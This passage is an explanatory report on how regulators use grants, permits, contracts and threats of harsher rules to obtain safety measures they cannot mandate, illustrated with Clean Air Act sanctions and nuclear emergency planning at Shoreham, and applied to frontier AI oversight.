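# How regulators obtain AI safety measures they cannot order directly

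## How a regulator can obtain what it cannot order

Regulators often want a safety measure that they have no legal power to require. In many cases they can still obtain it by tying it to something they control, such as a grant, a permit, a contract or the decision whether to write a harsher rule. Governments have used these methods with polluters, broadcasters, banks and drug companies. The methods matter for artificial intelligence because few laws let a government tell the developer of an advanced AI system how to build or test it.

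The national speed limit is a simple example of this method. In the United States, the states set the limits on their roads. In 1974 Congress wanted drivers to save fuel, so it cut off all federal highway construction money to any state with a limit above 55 miles per hour. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crossover Sanctions*, 33 states raised their limits immediately after Congress repealed the provision in 1995, so at least those states had been keeping to 55 for the money.

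Congress used funding leverage instead of a direct mandate. A direct mandate is a legal order to take a measure, backed by penalties for disobeying. Funding leverage makes a grant, payment or contract depend on a measure the recipient could otherwise refuse. A regulator can also use an approval condition, which requires an applicant to accept a commitment in order to obtain a license, merger clearance or other consent.

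A regulator with no money or permit to withhold may still have a power that the target does not want it to use. A conditional threat is a statement that the regulator will use such a power unless the target takes a measure the regulator may not be able to order. Norway, for example, got industry to sign waste agreements by threatening a tax on packaging. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) cites this case and that of German energy companies that faced a carbon tax. Sometimes the regulator specifies a fallback plan in advance, which is a rule or plan it will impose if the target's own plan is missing or inadequate.

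In each of these cases, the regulator lacks the power to order what it wants, so it uses a power it does have to make an offer that is costly to refuse. Congress wanted a speed limit and had the power to spend, so it offered highway money that a state would lose by refusing. *Governance by Shakedown*, by the political scientist Pollack (2026), describes an abusive version with much the same structure. Officials invoke a legal ground to activate some discretionary power, use it to harm or threaten a chosen target, and offer relief in return for concessions. Ordinary law enforcement also ends in settlements, but on Pollack's account it investigates before it punishes, picks its targets by evidence, and ties the remedy to the violation. The structure alone therefore doesn't determine whether a particular use of it is proper. Much depends on how closely the demand relates to the power behind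 it.

### The bargain as an inequality

Economists have a simple model of when such an offer succeeds. It comes from work on voluntary agreements between regulators and polluters, in particular Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. Let c be the cost to the firm of the measure the regulator wants. Let L be the cost of the fallback, and p the chance that the firm will face the fallback if it refuses. Refusal then costs the firm p × L on average, and it accepts if

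c ≤ p × L.

Suppose a fallback rule would cost a firm $400 million, and the firm puts the chance of the rule at 0.3. The firm will accept any measure costing up to $120 million. If an election or a lost vote cuts the chance to 0.1, that ceiling drops to $40 million, even if the rule's text stays the same. The firm would have accepted a $90 million measure before the chance fell but would refuse it afterwards, because a measure at that price is worth accepting only if the chance of the rule is at least 0.225.

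The regulator has reasons to settle for less than the full rule. The rule might not pass, while an agreement is certain and spares the regulator the work of getting the rule passed. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows that under standard assumptions there is always some agreement both sides prefer. The key assumption is that each further unit of pollution control costs more than the one before. Going 30 percent of the way to the rule then costs the firm less than 30 percent of L, so at p = 0.3 the firm would rather do that for certain than risk the full rule. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) reaches the same result for a single firm, and finds that a higher chance of legislation generally leads to more pollution control.

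In the 1998 model, p is given. Fleckinger and Glachant let the regulator raise it through effort, such as gathering evidence and making the case to legislators, so the firm can lower p by acting first. Suppose the rule would be worth $300 million to society after all costs, and that the effort needed to reach a probability p costs 500p² million dollars. The regulator does best at p = 0.3. If the firm first spends $20 million on easy steps of its own that bring $200 million of that benefit, the regulator has only $100 million left to gain, and its best p falls to 0.1. The most the firm will spend in total, including the $20 million, then falls from $120 million to $58 million (0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 20).

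Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that self-regulation of this kind makes society worse off when the regulator goes on to negotiate an agreement, and better off when it can only legislate. The mechanism seems to apply to AI companies too. Several of them publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Such a framework can be useful and still reduce the pressure on the legislature to pass a law.

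### Why the biggest threat may be a weak one

A regulator with a low p may not be able to make up for it with a larger L, because p tends to fall as L rises. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) includes this effect in its model, where the more an industry stands to lose from a tax, the harder it fights and the less likely the tax is to pass. The paper's example is President Clinton's energy tax of 1993. Lobbyists began planning against it before he took office, an alliance of 1,400 lobbies campaigned against it, and the White House withdrew it when it faced defeat in the Senate. The climate plan that followed relied on subsidies and voluntary programs.

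Suppose that every extra $100 million in the cost of the fallback takes five percentage points off its chance of passing. Starting from the invented case above:

| Cost of the fallback (L) | Chance that it comes (p) | Most the firm will accept (p × L) |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 0.30 | $120 million |
| $500 million | 0.25 | $125 million |
| $800 million | 0.10 | $80 million |
| $1 billion | 0 | nothing |

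Doubling the threat from $400 million to $800 million cuts what the regulator can obtain by a third, partly because of lobbying. Carrying out a drastic threat may also hurt the public or the regulator, and the target knows this. For example, an agency might have to close a plant that supplies a city with power. A threat is credible when the target expects the regulator to carry it out, because the regulator has the power to do so and can bear the consequences.

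When the threat is to withhold a grant or approval, L is the value of what would be lost, and p is often much higher because the agency may only have to say no, whereas a threatened law has to pass a legislature. This is a large part of why funding leverage and approval conditions can work where a threat of new rules would not.

Lyon and Maxwell also have evidence that regulatory threats do not explain every voluntary program. They interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about its voluntary programs. None mentioned a regulatory threat as important to creating the programs, and all said the agency typically used them where it had no statutory authority to act. Companies such as Johnson & Johnson joined for technical help, software and information about savings. The inequality therefore needs another term, b, for the value of any benefit the regulator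 offers. The firm accepts when c ≤ p × L + b, and if b is large enough, no threat is needed. The benefits in these programs were modest, however, so it is unclear how much a regulator can obtain this way. Segerson's (2018) *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

A threat against a whole industry raises a different problem, because one firm can refuse to act and rely on the others to comply. Dawson and Segerson give an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will otherwise tax both firms at $4 a unit. If both cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If one refuses, the other can still prevent the tax by cutting to 6, but it earns $84 while the refuser keeps its $100. If both refuse, the tax leaves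 each with $64.

Neither firm wants to be the one that cuts, but earning $84 is better than earning $64, so in equilibrium one firm makes the entire cut. The regulator meets its target, but at twice the total cost of an even split. With a stricter target of 12 units, the firm that cuts alone earns $36, the same as it would earn under the tax, so both firms refusing to cut is also a stable outcome. Threatening one named firm avoids this problem but invites complaints of favoritism.

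### What the law has to do with it

The value of p depends partly on courts. An agency needs statutory authority, which is power given to it by a statute, to issue any binding rule. Under the major questions doctrine, US courts hesitate to find that authority in vague wording when the stakes are large. Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* sets out one defense of the doctrine, which is that Congress grants such powers clearly when it means to grant them.

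Judicial review is the power of courts to set aside what an agency has done. In US federal law, the main statute allows it only for "final" agency action, and a threat seldom counts as final. A company that gives in to a warning may therefore have nothing it can challenge in court.

In law, coercion is pressure that a court treats as compulsion, so the target's consent no longer makes it lawful. US courts try to distinguish coercion from persuasion. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) calls this distinction "somewhat fictitious" because an official's words always have the power of the state behind them. Álvarez Ugarte also notes that courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated regulatory threats as a legal problem.

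A firm that expects to win in court should discount the threat only if it can wait for a ruling. As Pollack points out, an agency can freeze a grant in a day, but a court may take months to rule. The firm has to decide whether to comply before then, so an agency can still win large concessions with a legally weak threat.

Scholars disagree about whether agencies should work this way. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends threats for rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and a formal rule could rest on bad information, but finds them much harder to justify in settled ones. Brito (2014) replies that threats may not work and can be arbitrary. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Regulating in the Shadows* objects that limits on government exist for a reason, and that informal powers let agencies "achieve indirectly what they cannot achieve directly", often out of public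 view. Advanced AI fits Wu's description about as well as any industry could, which supports using informal tools. But if the technology never settles, agencies could use the same argument to avoid formal rules indefinitely.

### Frontier AI and the missing license

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. Some definitions are based on danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes models not yet known to be dangerous because many of the paper's proposed safeguards have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

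A frontier AI license would be a permission that a developer must hold before training, using internally or releasing such a model. Anderljung and colleagues list licensing of release, and potentially of development, among the ways to make developers meet safety standards; another is a supervisor that finds violations and punishes them. The practical difference is who has to move first. Under a license the developer must satisfy the regulator before it acts, and a regulator that can say no can also ask for commitments in return for a yes. (How far the law would let it go is a question for the later section on license design.)

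LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by a legal research institute, concludes that the US government would almost certainly need new legislation to set up such a license as part of a comprehensive regime. The survey is deliberately overinclusive, and most of the existing powers it lists are ones the government could use as leverage.

The nearest thing to a working mandate was a requirement to report information. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industry and national defense, lets the President collect information from companies. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 of 2023 to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests. A developer could still report an alarming result and release the model anyway. Another part of the Act might in theory let the government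 allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements. LawAI thought this unlikely, and no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War.

Export controls are a stronger tool. The Commerce Department can require a license for sending listed goods, software or data abroad, and it can impose a new requirement on a single company by letter. It did this to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022, with immediate effect. But the rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely, so they may not cover a developer that posts its model online for anyone to download, and closing that gap would raise free speech objections. In 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as described in a separate section below.

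The President can also seek safety measures through federal contracts, whose terms must have a "reasonably close nexus", or connection, to an economical and efficient system of procurement. LawAI expected safety terms in AI contracts to pass this lenient test. The President's power to put conditions on grants is less clear, because Congress controls spending. A company can avoid either kind of condition by forgoing the money. The government could make this harder by forbidding its contractors to deal with firms that ignore the terms, an approach LawAI calls novel and aggressive but likely to survive in court.

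The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to obtain AI safety measures through settlements. It has sued companies over careless data security as an unfair practice, and most of those cases ended with the company accepting specified security practices and outside audits. Several also required the company to delete models it had built on illegally collected data. The FTC could try the same against AI developers, one case at a time, if courts agreed that releasing a model without proper safety work is unfair to consumers. LawAI considers the remaining statutes, which include the laws on atomic secrets and biological weapons, mostly unlikely to work.

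A developer could train a model in the United States, use it only inside the company, export nothing, sell nothing to consumers and take no federal funds. Apart from the Defense Production Act, hardly any of these powers would reach that developer, even though an internal model can be the most capable one a company has.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act never depended on the order, but the Act needs periodic renewal. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so any use of the Act after that depends on a further renewal.

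The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President regulate or prohibit transactions with a foreign element during a declared emergency. LawAI had suggested using it to make cross-border sales of AI services depend on safety evaluations. The Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs that President Trump imposed under the act, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The case did not concern AI, but it bodes poorly for stretching the statute into a licensing scheme. By the time of the ruling, the administration had used the tariffs to conclude eighteen trade deals. As Pollack recounts, it then turned to other trade statutes for leverage and insisted that its partners honor the deals.

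## Air pollution plans: the threat of federal takeover

Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government sets a standard for how clean the air must be and asks each state for a plan to meet it. It cannot order a state to pass an air pollution law. But if a state submits no plan or an inadequate one, EPA can make it harder to build factories there, withhold highway money and eventually impose its own plan as a fallback.

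### From air standard to federal plan

EPA sets limits for six pollutants in outdoor air, including ozone, lead and carbon monoxide. Each state then has up to three years to submit a state implementation plan, which contains its emission limits, permit rules and timetables. The state chooses most of the measures itself. The Clean Air Act prescribes some for areas with bad air, as McCarthy (1997) notes in *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, a report for Congress.

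Section 110 of the Act gives EPA 12 months to rule on a complete plan. EPA must approve a plan that meets the Act's requirements. It can also approve one part and reject another, or approve a plan on the state's promise to adopt specific measures within a year. If the state breaks that promise, the approval turns into a rejection. When an approved plan later proves inadequate, EPA can call for a revision and set a deadline of up to 18 months.

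If a state's plan is missing, incomplete or rejected, EPA must issue a federal implementation plan within two years unless the state fixes the problem and EPA approves the fix. The same failure starts a sanctions clock under section 179 of the Clean Air Act, which the U.S. Code titles *Sanctions and consequences of failure to attain*. The clock also starts if a state fails to carry out an approved plan, but not merely because it misses the air standard. The Act lets EPA choose which sanction comes first, and EPA's regulation, *Selection of sequence of mandatory sanctions for findings* in the eCFR, normally applies the sanction on factories before cutting off highway funds.

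| Time since EPA's finding or rejection | What happens if the state has not fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| 18 months | New and expanding factories must offset their pollution two for one |
| 24 months | The area also loses most federal highway approvals and grants |
| 24 months | EPA reaches its deadline for issuing a federal plan |

The offset rule tightens an existing one. In an area that violates a standard, a company building a large new source of pollution must secure cuts from other sources nearby. In areas with a moderate ozone problem, the usual ratio is 1.15 to 1, according to a case in the Environmental Law Reporter (1996). A factory there that will emit 100 tons a year normally needs 115 tons of cuts, but under the sanction it needs 200. The added cost gives companies that plan to build a reason to press the state for a better air plan.

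The highway sanction stops the Department of Transportation from approving projects in the affected area. It exempts safety projects, public transit, bus lanes and other work that reduces pollution. If EPA finds that a state has acted in bad faith, both sanctions apply at 18 months. EPA may also withhold the grants that help pay for a state's air pollution staff, and it may impose sanctions before the 18 months are up.

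These automatic sanctions cover plans for areas with bad air and revisions EPA has called for. They generally do not cover the separate plans states must write to deal with pollution that drifts across their borders. If one of those plans fails, EPA has to rely mainly on the threat of a federal plan.

### Why EPA stopped giving states orders

The 1970 Act provided for federal plans but had no sanctions to make states write their own. This caused problems with car pollution. Cars were the main source of three of the six pollutants, and some cities could not meet the standards without inspecting cars or discouraging driving. In 1973 a federal court refused to let EPA postpone those measures. EPA then had to write many of them itself, although it thought federal enforcement was impractical.

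EPA responded by writing federal plans that consisted largely of orders to the states. The plan for the Washington area, described in the D.C. Circuit's *District of Columbia v. Train* (1975), ordered Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia to inspect almost every registered vehicle, require emission controls on many older ones, and add 475 buses to the regional fleet. Each also had to create at least 60 miles of bicycle lanes and send EPA the text of any statutes and regulations needed to enforce the vehicle programs. A state that did nothing would violate the federal plan, and EPA claimed it could then take enforcement action against the state as it would against a polluter. The court wrote that EPA had "shoved the responsibility for adopting regulations back onto the states".

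EPA went further in California, arguing that courts could fine state officials daily for contempt, put some state functions under a receiver, or make the state move money from one part of its budget to another. California sued, and in *Brown v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) the Ninth Circuit held that the Act allowed sanctions against a state that itself pollutes the air, but not against one that declines to regulate other polluters. The court warned that under EPA's reading of the Constitution, the states could become "puppets of a ventriloquist Congress".

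Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, had already sided with EPA in a case from Pennsylvania. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Circuits Split on Whether EPA May Require a State to Adopt* (1975), the court thought direct federal enforcement would be impractical and hardly less intrusive than an order to the state. The argument has some force, since a state might prefer running its own inspection stations to having federal officials run them. But EPA's plans did not allow a state to refuse, so it could not use the threat of refusal to bargain.

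Two more courts ruled against EPA that autumn, the D.C. Circuit in *District of Columbia v. Train* and the Fourth Circuit in *Maryland v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). Like the Ninth Circuit, they relied on the wording of the Act, partly to avoid the constitutional question. But the D.C. Circuit let EPA order bus lanes and bus purchases, reasoning that states run their own roads and transit systems.

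The dispute reached the Supreme Court, but before the Court ruled, EPA conceded that it could not require states to adopt regulations. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. Brown* (1977), the justices declined to review rules that EPA admitted it had to change, vacated the lower courts' judgments and sent the cases back. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that this rewarded EPA for conceding. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Refuses to Define EPA's Power to Require State Enforcement* (1977) complained that the decision would bring another long delay, and the decision did leave the states' duties unsettled. EPA dropped its demand for state regulations that June, as *District of Columbia v. Costle* records, but in December the Ninth Circuit also struck down part of the agency's revised inspection rules for California.

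In 1975 the Ninth Circuit pointed out that Congress could obtain a reluctant state's consent by putting conditions on federal spending there. Congress amended the Clean Air Act along these lines in August 1977. An area without an adequate plan could lose highway money and air pollution grants, and some areas faced a ban on building major new sources of pollution. EPA could also withhold sewage treatment grants. These sanctions had no grace period until Congress added one of 18 months in 1990.

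Congress also removed some unpopular measures from the fallback plan. In 1974 it barred EPA from requiring surcharges on parking. In 1977 it stopped EPA from imposing most programs that review new parking lots and other facilities for the traffic they attract. It also let governors have certain bridge tolls removed from a plan. States remain free to adopt all of these measures. The changes made a federal plan more tolerable, so states had less reason to write their own.

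### The rule against commanding states

The Supreme Court finally answered the constitutional question in *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about radioactive waste. It struck down a provision that made states choose between regulating the waste as Congress directed and taking ownership of it. The Court held that Congress may not order a state to enact or run a federal regulatory program. One of its reasons was that if Congress can make a state pass an unpopular law, voters may blame state officials for a decision that federal officials made.

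*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the anti-commandeering rule to state and local officers. The Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court applied the rule to a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, because it saw no meaningful difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one.

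*New York* also describes what Congress may do. It can regulate private companies itself, pay states to regulate them, or let states choose between regulating to a federal standard and leaving the job to federal officials. The Clean Air Act combines these methods. A state that refuses to write a plan risks highway money and a federal plan, but no court can hold its governor in contempt for refusing. (A separate constitutional test limits how much grant money Congress may put at risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the highway sanctions in 2015; the section on grants covers both.)

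The rule protects state governments, not companies. If Congress required AI developers to test their models, the developers could not invoke the rule. It would become relevant if Congress wanted state agencies to inspect the developers or run part of a licensing system.

### Two threats in California

In the early 1990s California had a serious smog problem, and EPA considered its car inspections weak. Thousands of private garages both tested cars and repaired them. EPA thought these garages caught far fewer polluting cars than stations that only did tests, since a garage might pass a car to please a customer or fail one to win repair work. In 1992 it issued a rule for the most polluted areas that presumed a test-and-repair system was only half as effective as a test-only one. A state could keep its garages, but it then had to make large pollution cuts elsewhere.

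California's legislature resisted, partly because the garages were small businesses with many customers. EPA threatened to withhold highway money. In January 1994, the Northridge earthquake brought down sections of freeway in Los Angeles. Cutting off highway money became very hard to defend, and EPA did not carry out its threat. In March the two sides agreed on a mixed system: most drivers could keep using their garages, while the cars most likely to pollute went to test-only stations.

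EPA got a stricter program than California had wanted, but not the one EPA had asked for. The threat led the state to settle, and the earthquake probably got it better terms. McCarthy's list of every area under sanctions between 1990 and October 1997 includes no part of California. In November 1995 Congress took away much of EPA's leverage over other states by forbidding it to discount test-and-repair programs automatically.

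The second threat was a federal plan for Los Angeles and neighboring areas. EPA had not been eager to write one, but environmental groups sued in the 1980s and a federal court eventually ordered it to act. The plan covered ships, aircraft and long-distance trucks as well as local businesses, and McCarthy reports that many regulated industries considered its measures draconian. It took effect on February 14, 1995. Congress rescinded it 55 days later, on April 10, through a military spending bill.

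The federal plan may still have had some effect. In November 1994, while EPA was finishing it, California submitted its own plan for meeting the ozone standard, which EPA later approved. State officials could tell their industries that a state plan would be less painful than a federal one. But the Act already required a state plan that month, so it is hard to know how much the threat added.

Both episodes fit the problem described earlier, that a bigger threat is often less likely to be carried out. The Los Angeles plan was costly enough to frighten the state's industries into action, but its cost also united them against it, and California had more members of Congress than any other state. A milder plan would have frightened them less but might have survived.

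### What EPA may not insist on

The Act limits what EPA can demand even when its threat is credible. In *Train v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may choose whatever mix of emission limits it likes, as long as the result meets the national standards. EPA can reject a plan that would leave the air too dirty, but it can't reject an adequate plan just because it prefers different measures.

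EPA tested this limit in the Northeast. A commission of northeastern states had asked it to require cars built to California's emission standards, which were stricter than the federal ones. EPA agreed, and in January 1995 it found the plans of twelve states and the District of Columbia inadequate. They could correct their plans by adopting the California standards or, in theory, by cutting the same amount of pollution in other ways, but EPA had concluded that there were not enough other ways.

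In *Virginia v. EPA* (1997), the D.C. Circuit threw out the demand. It held that section 110 does not let EPA make a state adopt a particular measure, and that an alternative no state could achieve did not give states a choice. The court also relied on other parts of the Act that stopped EPA from tightening the federal car standards itself before model year 2004.

EPA still got most of what it wanted, because the states had a power it lacked. Under the Act, a state with an air plan may adopt California's car standards on its own. New York and Massachusetts had already done so, and carmakers did not want to build different cars for different states. In 1998 the carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars across most of the country than federal law then required, and in return several northeastern states agreed not to enforce California's standards for some years. If the carmakers had refused, the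 states could lawfully have enforced those standards.

EPA also learned to write its demands differently. In 1998 it gave 22 states and the District of Columbia each a limit on total emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form ozone, and let them decide how to meet it. The limits assumed that states would control power plants, where cuts were cheapest, but states could cut emissions elsewhere, so in practice they had real alternatives, unlike in *Virginia*. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the program in 2000.

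Courts also review the federal plan itself. Unlike most threats, the plan is final agency action, so states and companies can sue as soon as EPA issues it. In the 1970s, EPA's plan for Baltimore told large employers to submit programs for getting their workers out of single-passenger cars. The Fourth Circuit struck down this requirement because EPA had not explained what would count as an adequate program and had given employers no chance to comment before it issued the rule.

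*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) involved a much larger plan. The Act requires each state to prevent pollution that significantly worsens the air in other states. In 2023 EPA rejected 21 states' plans for meeting this requirement under a new ozone standard, and issued a federal plan, known as the Good Neighbor Plan, for 23 states. The federal plan set limits for power plants and several other industries. EPA had chosen the measures based on their expected cost and effect across all 23 states together.

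Many states challenged the rejections in court, and judges soon put the rejections on hold for 12 of the 23 states, leaving only 11 to which the federal plan could apply. The remaining states argued that EPA had never explained why the same measures made sense for a smaller group, although commenters had raised the issue before the plan became final. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they would probably win on this point, and blocked enforcement while the case continued. In dissent, Justice Barrett argued that EPA's method did not depend on how many states took part.

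The Court did not question EPA's power to impose federal plans, but its decision shows a weakness in a fallback plan that covers many states at once. Each state that wins a delay gives the others a new argument against the federal plan, so a state has a reason to sue even if its own plan is poor. The states still covered became less likely to face the federal plan when others won in court, although their own pollution had not changed.

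### When the threat changed what states did

Between 1990 and October 1997, EPA notified states 855 times that a plan was missing, incomplete or rejected. McCarthy reports that it went on to impose the offset sanction in only 14 cases and the highway sanction in two, both in small areas of Montana and Missouri. Six of the 14 offset sanctions happened because EPA had closed during a federal government shutdown, and they ended when it reopened. The other eight amount to about one for every hundred notices.

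McCarthy infers that the threat of sanctions is often enough to prompt a state to act. The figures support this but don't prove it, because many notices concerned a single missing document that some states would have sent anyway. EPA also decides whether a corrected plan is good enough, so it can end a dispute by accepting less. The figures show that states nearly always produced a plan EPA would approve, but they don't show that states cut more pollution.

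The highway sanction is also milder than it sounds. At the time, highway money remained available for four years, so a state that corrected its plan within that period still got the money. Suppose a sanction delays $400 million of projects by one year, and the delay costs the state 5 percent of their value. The state loses $20 million, which is the value of L in the inequality c ≤ p × L. A threat of this size can make a state finish its paperwork, but it is less likely to make a legislature accept a program that voters hate.

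The penalty is modest, but its political effect can be larger. McCarthy notes that state officials sometimes use the threat themselves, warning their legislatures that highway money will stop unless they pass a bill. A governor who already wants cleaner air can then blame Washington for the cost. This helps explain why the penalty gets results, but it also brings back some of the confusion over blame that worried the Court in *New York*.

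Automatic deadlines make the threat more credible. Buzbee (2010), in *Clean Air Act Dynamism and Disappointments*, observes that agencies sometimes avoid a crackdown for fear of angering the legislators who control their budgets. Under section 179, the sanction applies at 18 months unless EPA finds that the state has fixed the problem, so EPA does not have to decide to punish anyone. EPA can still avoid a confrontation by delaying the finding that starts the 18-month period. If it proposes to approve a revised plan, it can also suspend the sanctions while it finishes its review.

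McCarthy reports that both EPA and the states generally considered a federal plan a greater burden than the highway sanction, and that EPA rarely imposed one. The plans that failed politically, in the 1970s and again in Los Angeles, tried to change how millions of people drove or how a regional economy worked. EPA lacked the staff to run such programs and the public support to defend them.

Federal plans for power plants have done much better. In 2011 EPA imposed limits on power plants in more than two dozen states to reduce pollution that crossed state lines, and the Supreme Court upheld its approach in 2014. These plants are few and large, and most already measured their emissions continuously. EPA could run the program without help from the states, so it lost little by carrying out the threat. Frontier AI developers are also few, so regulating them would be more like regulating power plants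 than a city's drivers. But EPA knew how to measure sulfur dioxide, and an AI regulator would need comparably reliable tests before it could write its own fallback plan.

### Federal plans in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has largely stopped using federal plans to push states toward stricter controls. In March 2025 EPA announced that it would end the Good Neighbor Plan and work through a backlog of state plans. In January 2026 it proposed to approve eight states' plans for dealing with pollution that crosses their borders. Approval would remove the legal basis for a federal plan in those states.

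EPA has also used its approval power against a state that wanted to do more. In July 2025 it proposed to reject part of Colorado's plan for reducing haze in national parks, objecting that the plan would close a coal-fired power unit against its owner's wishes. States that disagree with a rejection may now find it easier to choose a favorable court. In *Oklahoma v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Oklahoma and Utah could challenge the rejection of their ozone plans in their regional appeals court, not in Washington as EPA wanted.

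The sanctions rule was still in force in August 2026, with the same 18- and 24-month deadlines. The deadlines start only when EPA finds a plan missing, inadequate or unenforced, so they put no pressure on a state whose weak plan EPA is willing to approve.

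## Nuclear emergency plans: licenses that depended on local governments

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted states and counties to plan how they would protect people living near reactors. It had no power to order this, and under the later rule against commanding states, Congress could not have given it that power. But the NRC licensed the utilities that ran the reactors, so it refused to let a new reactor run at full power without an adequate emergency plan for the surrounding area.

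Because a reactor's license depended on local emergency plans, a county that opposed the reactor could stop it by not taking part in the planning. Suffolk County, on Long Island, did this with the Shoreham plant, which cost $5.3 billion and never went into service.

### Where the veto came from

Before the Three Mile Island accident, state and local governments wrote nuclear emergency plans voluntarily, if at all. The President's Commission on the accident found that the response outside the plant was "dominated by an atmosphere of almost total confusion", according to a filing in the NRC's records. The commission recommended that no utility receive a license until state authorities had a plan and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had evaluated it.

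The NRC adopted such a rule in August 1980. In the notice of the rule, which agency lawyer Cutchin (1980) sent to a licensing board that month, the NRC said it would not license a new reactor without "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Plans had to cover about 10 miles around the plant for airborne radiation and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. Local authorities had to be able to alert the public within about 15 minutes of a warning from the plant. FEMA would judge the state and local plans, while the NRC would judge the utility's plan and decide whether all the plans together were adequate. A utility could buy sirens, but it had no authority to close roads or order an evacuation, so it needed the cooperation of the state and the county.

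Some commenters warned the NRC that the rule would in effect give states and counties a veto over nuclear plants, and a few suggested asking Congress for the power to make those governments plan. The NRC answered that local governments could already stop a reactor in other ways, such as zoning. It acknowledged that a zoning decision generally comes once, while the new rule required local officials to renew their commitment periodically. It expected those officials to act "as partners in this undertaking". As a precaution, it rejected a version of the rule that would have shut reactors down automatically when a local plan failed.

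Congress had been less optimistic, and in June 1980 it passed a law that gave the NRC two ways to license a reactor. The NRC was to rely on a state or local plan that met its standards if there was one. Otherwise, it could accept a "State, local, or utility plan" that gave reasonable assurance of public safety, because Congress did not want to penalize a utility when a state failed to plan. The NRC covered this second route in one vague provision of its rule, without specifying how a utility could make up for the absence of the police. Under that provision, a utility could argue that the gaps in a plan were insignificant, that it had made up for them, or that there were other compelling reasons to let the plant run.

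### Suffolk County refuses to plan

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) began planning the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1965 and finished it in 1984, ten years late. State and county officials argued that nobody could evacuate the area in an accident, because water surrounds Long Island on three sides and its roads are crowded even on an ordinary day.

The county could not ban the plant as unsafe. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, federal law leaves nuclear safety to the NRC, while states decide whether they need a plant and what electricity should cost. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new reactors because the state justified it by the cost of nuclear waste. A moratorium based on safety would have failed. But no federal law made a county write an emergency plan, so the federal government used the license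 to get one. Suffolk had no power to refuse the license itself, but by declining to write a plan it could hope to get the NRC to refuse it.

On February 23, 1983, Suffolk County asked the NRC to end the licensing case, arguing that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". The utility, LILCO, opposed the motion in a brief the next month (LILCO, 1983), and the case continued. Governor Mario Cuomo, who took office that year, also refused to approve an evacuation plan, so LILCO wrote its own.

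The NRC also required a rehearsal, in which local officials typically took part. The county made it a crime to play the role of a county official in a drill that its legislature opposed. In February 1986, a federal court struck down this law, holding that the Atomic Energy Act overrode it (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). The county still did not have to take part in rehearsing LILCO's plan.

### The NRC accepts a substitute

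Later in 1986 the NRC ruled that it had to consider LILCO's plan even though the state and county had refused to take part. It reasoned that in a real accident, state and county officials would have a duty to help and would use the utility's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". This argument became known as the realism doctrine.

In October 1987 the NRC turned the doctrine into a rule. The NRC (1988) reported receiving about 11,500 individual letters on the proposal, 27,000 form letters, and petitions signed by some 16,300 people. The House of Representatives had voted 261 to 160 that August against blocking the rule at two plants. The 1980 law had expired by then, but the NRC relied on its general authority over nuclear safety. Only two pending applications, Shoreham and Seabrook in New Hampshire, involved a government that refused to plan.

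To use the rule, a utility must show that it can't meet the normal standards mainly because a state or local government refuses to take part. It must also have made a sustained, good-faith effort to persuade that government to participate. The NRC then judges the utility's plan by the same 16 standards it applies to a state or local plan, making allowance for what a utility can't do alone. It assumes that officials would do their best in an emergency, and it may presume that they would generally follow the utility's plan.

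A government can rebut that last presumption, for example by producing an adequate plan of its own that it would actually use, but that would give the NRC the plan it wanted in the first place. The rule also lets the utility hold its rehearsal without governments that refuse to attend.

### Would officials follow a plan they had rejected?

Massachusetts, New York, the Union of Concerned Scientists and several towns near Seabrook challenged the rule. They argued that the NRC could not reasonably presume that officials would follow a plan they had refused to help write. The First Circuit disagreed in *Massachusetts v. United States* (1988). It thought officials who opposed a plant might well follow the only available plan if an accident occurred, and it noted that governments generally preferred a planned response to an improvised one. The ruling covered only the rule as written, so opponents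 could still contest its use at a particular plant.

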